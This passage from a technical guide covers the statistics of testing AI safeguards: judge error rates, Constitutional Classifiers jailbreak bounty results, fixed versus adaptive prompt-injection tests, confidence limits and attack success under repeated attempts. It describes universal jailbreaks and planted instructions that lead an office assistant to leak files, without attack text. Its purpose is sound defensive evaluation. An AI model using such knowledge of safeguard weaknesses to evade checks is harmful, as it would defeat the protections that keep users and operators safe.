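### Errors by the judge

Even with a good list of requests, a judge sometimes records a failed attack as a success or a successful attack as a failure. If a successful attack counts as a positive, the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that it records as successes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it records as successes.

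If the true success rate is α, real successes contribute α × TPR to the measured rate. The remaining share of attacks, 1 − α, failed, and the judge wrongly adds (1 − α) × FPR. The total is:

Expected measured rate = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

This version of the formula assumes one response per goal and the same error rates for every response.

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts and 1% of them succeed. A judge that flags every success but has a false-positive rate of 2% will record the 100 real successes and another 198 false ones. The measured rate is 2.98%, about three times the true rate, and about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false. The table shows results for the same judge at other true rates.

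| True success rate | Real successes recorded | False successes recorded | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 2.00% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 199 | 2.49% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | 2.98% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 11.8% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 51% |

The judge is accurate enough to test a weak defence, where an error of one or two percentage points hardly matters, but not a strong one. A perfect control would appear to fail 2% of the time, and halving the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5% would lower the measured rate by only a sixth.

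An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With a measured rate of 2.98%, a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 2%, the corrected rate is 1%. But this result is very sensitive to the FPR. If the FPR were 1%, the true rate would be 2%, and if it were 2.5%, the true rate would be about 0.5%. The firm therefore has to check many failed attacks by hand to estimate the FPR precisely enough for the correction to be of much use.

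A judge's error rates measured on one system may also be wrong for another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the first system's responses, but 76% and 16% on the second's. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, so they recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method.

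*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that LLM judges can perform very badly on the output of attacks. Human labellers examined 6,642 attack responses from four models, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and rated only 1,437 of them harmful. The labellers used a broad standard, counting a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its content was wrong. The study then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses for each combination of model and attack. On average, these judges were right only slightly more than half the time.

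These errors can change which attack looks strongest. An attack that generates many responses gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

The researchers corrected the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. In the worked example the precision is 100 out of 298, so the corrected rate is again 1%. This correction omits real successes that the judge overlooked, which the researchers could not count because they had labelled only flagged responses. Adding judges did not solve the problem either, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

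Testers can avoid much of this trouble when a fixed rule can determine success. To test the office assistant, the firm could mark certain files as confidential and check its transfer log for any sent to an outside address. No comparable rule can determine whether a long technical answer would help someone build a weapon, so those tests must rely on fallible judges.

### Three figures for Constitutional Classifiers

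*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from giving information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier examines the user's input and another examines the model's answer as it appears. An LLM generated much of their training data from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The main concern was universal jailbreaks, which are methods that reliably get detailed answers to the great majority of dangerous questions in a field.

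The work produced a success rate on a fixed set of attacks, a record of what human attackers achieved, and a refusal rate on ordinary traffic. These results measure different things, and not all of them come from the same system.

The first figure comes from a later version of the classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that 86% of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded against Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. Sharma and colleagues tested only prompts that had already worked on a model with no safety training. An LLM judge counted an answer as a success if, among other conditions, it covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted model's answers.

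The rates were very different on a sample of prompts from human attackers. The ordinary model gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts without classifiers, and the classifiers reduced this to 0.5%. Sharma and colleagues think the 14% rate was low because people had altered the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. This test used an earlier version of the classifiers and a stricter criterion, which counted an attack as successful only if the answer had at least half the detail of an unrestricted one. The gap between 4.4% and 0.5% therefore does not show that one version was better.

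Anthropic offered human red teamers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports answered all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. The result is evidence of what these people could find in that time and for that reward, but it is not a miss rate.

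The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product. The later version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak came from testing the prototype, so they can't be combined with the later version's 0.38 points to describe a single system.

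For a demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers guarding against chemical-weapons questions. In a week, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four of them got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants had an easier task than real attackers would, because they received an automatic grade for each answer and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, nobody could have predicted how long such a search would take from the 4.4% measured on synthetic prompts.

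*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute and guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. A larger classifier then examines whatever the probe flags as suspicious. The table compares the results for the two generations.

| Question | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
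|---|---|---|
| How many attacks in a fixed set succeed? | 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them (later version) | About 1.4% for a probe alone, tested on a different Claude model |
| What did human attackers find? | No universal jailbreak in about 4,720 hours (prototype) | One serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours |
| How much ordinary traffic does the system refuse? | 44% (prototype), 0.38 points more than without classifiers (later version) | 0.05% |

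Cunningham and colleagues report 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. The vulnerability was an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The figure measures how often testers discovered such an attack, and one discovery is very little data for estimating that rate. An analyst should not use five in a million as the chance that an attack succeeds in an attack tree, because someone who already has the working attack would succeed far more often.

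The result also depends on who is searching. For an intermediate design, participants in the bounty programme found no jailbreak that drew answers to every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rates are also hard to compare. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, a drop of nearly nine-tenths. However, the 0.38% was an increase over an unprotected model, measured in a small sample, for classifiers trained on a different list of forbidden content. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of traffic, so their new rate is about a third lower than that version's.

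A refusal rate on real traffic also gives no information about misses. Almost all the traffic is legitimate, so the rate mostly reflects false alarms. Measuring the miss rate on the same traffic would require finding the harmful conversations that the classifiers did not flag.

### Why a fixed attack set gives no upper limit

A fixed attack set contains attacks that someone wrote before the test and did not revise after seeing how the control responded. The measured miss rate is an average over those attacks:

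Miss rate = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here mᵢ is the probability that the control misses attack i, and wᵢ is the share of attempts that use it. In a test on 1,000 documents, every weight is 1/1,000, but a real attacker chooses the weights. For a classifier with no randomness, each mᵢ is either 0 or 1, so if an attacker keeps reusing one text that gets through, the miss rate is 100%, even if the average over the test set was 5% or 0.1%.

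The difficulty of finding such a text protects the firm, and a fixed test does not measure that difficulty. An adaptive test measures it at least partly, because the testers watch what the control does and revise their attacks. In the experiments that CAISI describes, the best standard attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 11% of cases. CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then developed attacks for that model using one set of simulated office tasks. On a separate set that they had kept aside, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, messaging and banking settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the firm.

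Adaptive tests of published defences support the same conclusion. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes adaptive attacks that fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded much more often than fixed ones.

The 81% from adaptive attacks is closer to a minimum than a maximum for a capable attacker, because someone with more skill or time could use the same attacks or find better ones. It could still be too high for most of the people who will try. An attacker who copies instructions from the internet and never revises them may do no better than the 11%.

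Fixed sets are still useful because they cost little money to run and are repeatable. A firm can run the same 1,000 documents after every update to see whether the classifier has become worse at catching known attacks. The test stops working if the developers train the classifier on those documents, because the score then improves even if the classifier is no better at catching other attacks.

Another approach is to measure the attacker's effort. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the AI Security Institute, describes how a developer could estimate the effort malicious users would need to get past its safeguards, then use that estimate to model how much misuse the extra difficulty would prevent. An estimate such as "about 30 hours for an experienced tester" is less convenient than a percentage because it does not fit directly into a tree. But effort is the quantity that matters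 against an attacker who searches for a way past the safeguards, and the analyst can combine the estimate with a judgement about how many attackers would spend that long.

### What to write in the risk register

A risk register is an organisation's list of its known risks, with the likelihood and consequences of each and the controls against it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes how developers of advanced AI systems who want to prevent misuse can produce the evidence for an entry. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it is considering, and what it assumes about them. It then lists the safeguards, including those that control who can use the system and those that keep the defences effective over time. Next, it gathers evidence from red teaming, fixed datasets and automated attacks, and outsiders either produce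 some of this evidence or review it. Finally, it plans regular reassessments and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

Setting the requirement before choosing a test makes it harder to pick a test just because its result looks good. The office assistant's requirement might be that an outsider with no account and a week to try cannot get a confidential file. Running 1,000 old attacks once each would not test that, though it might still give a usable figure for careless attackers.

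An entry for the incoming-text classifier could look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Attack population | 1,000 planted instructions in English business documents, taken from public collections; no calendar entries |
| Attacker's budget | One attempt per instruction, with no sight of the classifier's verdicts |
| Judge | Two employees confirmed that each document contains a working instruction; a document counts as missed if the classifier lets it through |
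| Operating threshold | 0.5, which blocks 1% of 10,000 ordinary documents |
| Model version | Classifier version 3.2 |
| Date of test | 14 September 2026 |
| Result | 50 missed out of 1,000, or 5% |

The entry gives the result as both a count and a percentage because the count determines how precise the percentage is. It lists the false-alarm rate with the threshold so that nobody can improve the miss rate by blocking more legitimate work without the record showing it. For the action judge, the firm would also have to record the version of the assistant's model, since a new model may produce different transfers for the judge to examine.

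A change to any item is also a reason to run the test again, for instance when someone raises the threshold to 0.8 to reduce complaints. The date is a reminder to repeat the test even if nothing inside the firm has changed.

A supplier's claim that its product blocks 99% of attacks fills in only the last row. The firm can ask for the missing details or test the product on its own documents. Until it does either, the analyst should enter a wide range for the miss rate and record the 1% as the supplier's figure.

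## How low a failure rate can testing demonstrate?

A classifier that catches all 300 attacks in a test may still have a miss rate above zero. If it misses one attack in 1,000 on average, it has a 74% chance of catching all 300. But the firm can calculate the highest miss rate at which a perfect result would still be plausible, which statisticians call an upper confidence limit.

### The rule of three

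Suppose a control misses each attack with probability p and the tests are independent. The probability that it misses none of n attacks is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a miss rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result has exactly a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a test of n attempts produces no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is roughly 3/n, unless n is very small. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no misses, 300 tests are enough to claim a miss rate below 1%, 3,000 are enough for below 0.1%, and about 3 million are needed for below one in a million. At 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

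The 95% means that if analysts calculated limits this way for many controls, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the controls' true failure rates. The probability that a particular control's failure rate is below its limit may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the analyst knew about the control beforehand.

Running even 300 tests can require many more inputs when the control is late in a chain. Only about one planted document in 100 reaches the office assistant's action judge, so the firm would need about 30,000 documents to test the judge on 300 transfers. If the judge caught all 300, the test would show only that its miss rate was below 1%.

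### Exact intervals for a few misses

When a test produces some misses, the analyst can use the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For x misses in n tests, the 95% interval has these limits:

- Lower limit: the miss rate at which x or more misses would have a 2.5% chance
- Upper limit: the miss rate at which x or fewer misses would have a 2.5% chance

Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly instead of an approximation that fails for small counts.

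| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 1,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 miss in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 3 misses in 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 50 misses in 1,000 | 5% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| 5 misses in 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11.3% |

The upper limit for zero misses is 0.37% here, rather than the rule of three's 0.3%, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% beyond each limit. Two suppliers could therefore report different limits from identical results, so a firm should ask whether a reported limit is one-sided or two-sided.

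Each miss increases the number of tests needed to demonstrate a low failure rate. To show that the rate is below 0.1% with one-sided 95% confidence, a firm needs about 3,000 tests with no misses, 4,740 with one miss, or 6,300 with two.

Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's newer classifiers. If the attempts were independent tests, the exact interval for the failure rate would run from 0.13 to 28 per million, with the upper end more than 200 times the lower. That interval is too narrow, because the same people made many attempts each and learned from earlier ones.

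### How much the prior decides

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution for what the analyst believes about the miss rate before the test. The Beta distribution is a convenient choice because the arithmetic is simple. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the control misses x of n attacks, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Its mean is:

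(a + x) / (a + b + n)

The prior thus has the same effect as an earlier test with *a* misses and *b* catches. The next table applies four priors to the same result, 300 tests with no misses. The uniform prior treats all miss rates as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The 95% limit now means that, given the prior, the miss rate has a 95% probability of being below that value.

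| Prior | Mean before the test | Mean after the test | 95% limit after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Sceptical, Beta(5, 95) | 5% | 1.25% | 2.3% |
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 2999) | 0.03% | 0.03% | 0.09% |

The sceptical and optimistic analysts saw the same 300 tests, but their limits on the failure rate differ by a factor of 25. The optimistic prior carries as much weight as 3,000 tests, so 300 more hardly change it.

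The choice of prior matters less when a test records misses. After 50 misses in 1,000 tests, the first three priors all give a mean miss rate of 5.0% or 5.1%. The optimistic prior gives 1.3%, far below the observed 5%, which should make an analyst doubt that prior. A test with no misses could not have revealed this conflict. When failures are rare, an analyst should therefore report results for several priors, or at least the evidence behind the one they chose.

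### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but collections of attacks often contain near-duplicates. Suppose a firm writes 300 planted instructions and has a program reword each one ten times. If the classifier always gives the ten versions the same verdict, 3,000 clean tests contain no more information than 300, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%. If the verdicts agree only partly, the limit is between the two. The firm cannot estimate the agreement from a clean test, because it has no misses to check for grouping. It has to judge from the texts, or count each original instruction as one test.

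The tests may also differ from real attacks. If 10% of real attacks are of a kind that the tests omit, and the classifier misses 20% of those, the overall miss rate is at least 2%, even if the classifier catches every attack in three million tests of the other kinds.

A limit on the failure rate also applies only to the version the firm tested. Retraining made Anthropic's auto-mode classifier miss 2% of the attacks it used to catch. At that rate, a control that had caught all 3,000 test attacks would miss 60 of them after retraining. The firm has to start the count again for the new version, preferably with new attacks.

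Repeating a test until the classifier passes causes a similar error. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of catching all 300 attacks in a fresh set. If a supplier tries 14 such sets, the chance that the classifier passes at least one is about half. The supplier should count every attack it tested since the last change to the classifier, including those in the failed sets.

Errors in judging the results also affect the limit. If the judge detects only 80% of real misses, 3,000 tests with no recorded misses support an upper limit of 0.125% on the miss rate, not 0.1%.

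### The argument from software reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and reactors have argued about these limits for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in civil aircraft. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge could conclude from t₀ hours of operation without a failure. The probability of surviving a further t hours is:

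t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, there is therefore a 50% chance of another 1,000. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, an observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours. Similarly, if we start from a uniform prior, a classifier that has caught all n attacks in testing has a probability of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) of catching the next m. After catching 300 out of 300, it has a 50% chance of catching the next 300 and a 9% chance of catching the next 3,000.

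*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, also 1993) reaches the same conclusion by calculating test times. If a system must have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission, its mean time to failure has to be about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait about 114 years.

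Testing can still take far too long when testers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed faults. On the fitted trend, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once testers had removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. They also warn that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no upper limit on the harm.

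Other evidence, such as a developer's record, gives only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded in all ten earlier projects, an observer with no prior knowledge of its reliability should still expect a 1 in 12 chance of failure in the next. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that no method then available could demonstrate such extreme reliability in complex software. As one alternative, they discuss designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on extreme reliability. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, nobody could assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software.

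Part of the argument is weaker for classifiers, because a firm can test a classifier on many documents at once, whereas an aircraft computer has to run through its missions. At 100 documents a second, 3 million tests take just over eight hours. The difficulty is obtaining 3 million distinct attacks that resemble real ones and confirming that each would work. Littlewood and Strigini's later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), describes the same shift for ordinary software. Fast computers made very long simulated tests practical, so doubts about the test equipment and how failures are recognised became more important.

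### Replies and conservative priors

Readers often took Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper to set a fixed limit on what testing can demonstrate, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ failures per demand. Littlewood and Strigini reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

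Conservative Bayesian inference offers a way to use prior knowledge without inventing a complete prior. The assessor states only the beliefs that they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe an assessor who has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding bound b. After n clean tests, the lowest confidence consistent with that belief is:

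θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

This worst case places all the favourable belief exactly at the goal and all the rest just above the bound. Suppose the firm is 50% confident that its classifier misses at most 0.1% of attacks (the goal), and wants to show that it misses at most 1% (the bound). After 300 clean tests, its confidence that the classifier meets the bound should be at least 94%, or at least 79% if its initial confidence was only 20%. The firm still has to justify its initial confidence, but it no longer has to specify the probability of every possible miss rate.

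The result is conservative only about the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that conservatism is relative to the claim being assessed, since the least favourable prior for one claim may not be so for another. They also report earlier findings that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

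Salako and Zhao show how much the assumption of independent tests matters by letting the assessor doubt it. In their model, a long run of tests without failures first raises the assessor's confidence in the software and eventually lowers it. The software may be good, but the tests may also have been too easy, or the testers may have missed failures.

In a simplified example, a classifier misses 0.1% of attacks. An analyst believes there is a 90% chance that the test of this classifier is sound and a 10% chance that it is faulty and would show no misses however the classifier performed. A sound test of 3,000 attacks has only a 5% chance of showing no misses, so if the test shows none, the probability that it was sound falls from 90% to 31%.

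In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a few isolated failures therefore justify more confidence than no failures. The exception is software simple enough that it could have no faults. Perfection would also explain an endless run without failures, so confidence levels off instead of falling. They do not expect perfection from the learned components of self-driving cars, and there is no more reason to expect it from a prompt-injection classifier. A firm can reduce the doubt by including attacks it knows the classifier misses and checking that the test records them.

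### Forecasting from near misses

A clean test contains more information if the tester can measure how close each attack came to succeeding. Because an LLM usually samples its words, a request that it refuses today may succeed on a later attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method estimates the highest elicitation probability among many more requests than the tester can examine:

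1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's own word probabilities.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
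4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

For example, suppose that the top 1 in 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the fitted scores follow a straight line, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in requests. The forecast is about 0.2% for the top 1 in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top 1 in 100,000. A test of 1,000 requests might therefore produce no harmful answer, even though the forecast for 100,000 requests includes one that succeeds about once in 60 attempts.

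The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. It holds if the upper tail of the scores follows one common pattern, the Gumbel distribution, and if the test is large enough to reach that tail. The forecast also requires that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts, which they compared with the highest probability found among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), compared with about 250 (2.4 powers of ten) for a simpler method that fitted the whole distribution. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If this percentage and the average error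 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. Most of these large errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They were more accurate in a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, where the average error was a factor of 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). An analyst who uses such a forecast in a risk analysis should give it a range that covers errors of at least a factor of ten.

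Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three powers of ten. They did not study changes in the kind of request between test and use, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. For the office assistant, the method is suited to estimating how often the model follows planted instructions, since that can vary between attempts. It does not apply directly to a classifier with no randomness, because every elicitation probability is then 0 or 1. An analyst could extrapolate from the classifier's scores instead, but the experiments provide no evidence of how accurate that would be.

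### Lower bounds for one prompt

Sampling gives an upper bound on the probability of a rare failure, but the lower bound stays at zero until a failure appears. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate a lower bound above zero before any failure appears in a sample. The method covers a single fixed prompt.

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The possible answers form a tree, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. The full tree is far too large to examine, so the method expands only the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When the text on a branch meets the test for harmfulness, the method adds that branch's probability to a running total and stops expanding the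 branch, because the answer will remain harmful whatever follows.

The total cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer, because it includes only branches that the method has found to be harmful. The method chooses branches by comparing the model's internal activity with its activity on known harmful and harmless answers. Poor choices make the total a less useful lower bound, but it remains valid.

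Nazeri and colleagues asked a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, and the Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the probability of one was between 3.8% and 5.2%, depending on the settings. The tree search gave lower bounds on that probability from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ to 6 × 10⁻⁷. At the setting with the highest lower bound, the true probability could be anywhere from about 6 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9%, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

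A lower bound on the failure rate can prove that a system fails a requirement. For a question about robbing banks, the best bound was 1.34 × 10⁻⁶, which disproves the claim that the model gives a harmful answer less than once in a million times at that setting. Ordinary sampling might take about 750,000 answers on average to find one harmful answer. The search also produces harmful answers that developers can use in further training.

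A lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer cannot prove that a system is safe. If the bound is 10⁻¹⁴, the true probability could be 10⁻¹⁴ or 10%, and a low bound may mean only that the search looked in the wrong branches. The bound also depends on the test for harmfulness. In several experiments the test was a list of words, and one answer that counted as harmful began by warning that the act was illegal.

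The firm could use the method to check one planted instruction if it had access to the token probabilities of the assistant's model. If the lower bound on the probability of obedience exceeded what the firm could accept, the model would need another control in front of it. If the lower bound was tiny, the firm would still need an upper bound from repeated sampling. Neither bound would apply to an instruction with different wording.

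## What happens when an attacker can keep trying?

The office assistant leaks a file in only 0.1% of attacks through a document, but an attacker who fails can send another document. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 1,000 documents has a 63% chance of getting a file. With calendar entries, which succeed 2% of the time, the attacker needs about 50 attempts for the same chance.

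### When a second try is a fresh chance

A classifier with no randomness gives the same result each time an attacker resends a document, but the assistant's model may respond differently to the same text. The table shows the results for an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts through documents. In every row, the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success.

| What changes between attempts | Chance of at least one leak |
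|---|---|
| New text each time, and every control judges it afresh | 63% |
| Same text; the model and the action judge may change their response | 5% |
| Same text; only the model may change its response | 0.5% |
| Same text; nothing changes | 0.1% |

In the second row, the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the text is among the 5% that the incoming-text classifier misses. If it is, each attempt has a 2% chance of causing a leak, and 1,000 attempts make a leak almost certain. If it isn't, no number of attempts will succeed. The risk from an attacker with 1,000 rewordings of one instruction probably falls between the first two rows, because the classifier may treat many of the rewordings alike.

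### Goals that differ in difficulty

Attackers' goals also differ in difficulty, as the five malicious tasks in CAISI's tests did. ASR@N is the share of goals that an attacker achieves at least once in N attempts at each.

A firm that knows only the average success rate of single attempts cannot tell how much an attacker will gain by retrying. Suppose that average is 1%. If every goal has a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will achieve about 63% of the goals. If attempts always succeed for one goal in a hundred and never for the rest, the same attacker will still achieve only 1%.

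Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 document describing the model's safety tests, reports on an automated attacker called Shade that tried 200 times in each of several test scenarios to plant instructions. The figures below are for the model with extended thinking and no additional safeguards. The third column shows what the formula would predict if all the scenarios were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

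| Test | Attempts that succeeded | Predicted scenarios with a success | Actual scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The share of successful attempts is nearly the same in both tests, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 7% of scenarios on the computer-use test and 33% on the other. About 15 of the 2,800 computer-use attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in about 7.5% of attempts in that scenario and never in the other 13.

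The same card reports results on a fixed collection of 1,130 attacks from a public competition. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. The formula gives 38%. For Opus 5, the rate rose from 0.2% to 2.0%, while the formula gives about 3%. When some goals are easier than others, the actual rate is always lower than the formula gives for the average, because more attempts at an easy goal add nothing once one has succeeded.

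The number of attempts also affects how useful a safeguard appears. Anthropic reported that in a computer-use test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, its safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 17.8% to 9.7%, a reduction of almost half. With 200 attempts, the rate fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, or just over a quarter. A buyer who saw only the first pair of figures would overestimate the protection against a persistent attacker.

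Few developers publish enough data for this comparison. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic's showed how prompt-injection success grew with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's gave a single score.

### The Beta-binomial model

Testing 1,000 attempts at every goal is expensive, so a tester may want to forecast ASR@1000 from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a method called SABER. They assume that each goal has its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and that these chances vary between goals according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. An analyst can use the same distribution to express uncertainty about one miss rate, but here it describes real differences between goals. The forecast follows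 in three steps:

1. A goal with success chance θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N.
2. The average of this probability over the Beta distribution is the share of goals still safe after N attempts. It equals B(a, b + N) / B(a, b), where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta distribution's total probability equal 1.
3. When N is large, this share is close to C × N^(−a). The constant C is Γ(a + b) / Γ(b), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

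The forecast is therefore:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−a)

The exponent a reflects how many goals have a success chance close to zero. When a is small, there are many such goals, and the share of goals still safe falls slowly as the attacker keeps trying.

Feng and colleagues use Beta(0.4, 4) in their simulations. Its mean is 0.4 / 4.4, or about 9%, and C is about 1.69. The table compares this distribution with a system where every goal has that same average chance.

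| Attempts at each goal | Goals achieved if all have a 9.1% chance | Goals achieved under Beta(0.4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 96% |

If success chances per attempt follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution, about 30% of goals have a chance below 1%, and about 12% have a chance below 0.1%. Most of the goals an attacker still hasn't achieved after a long attack are these hard ones. Once N is large, each tenfold increase in attempts lets the attacker achieve about 60% of the remaining goals. Achieving 95% of goals takes about 6,600 attempts at each, compared with 32 if every goal had the average chance of success.

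To fit the model, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the values of a and b that make those counts most probable. The version that usually performed best in the paper then starts from the measured result and uses only a:

Share still safe at N = share still safe at n × (n / N)^a

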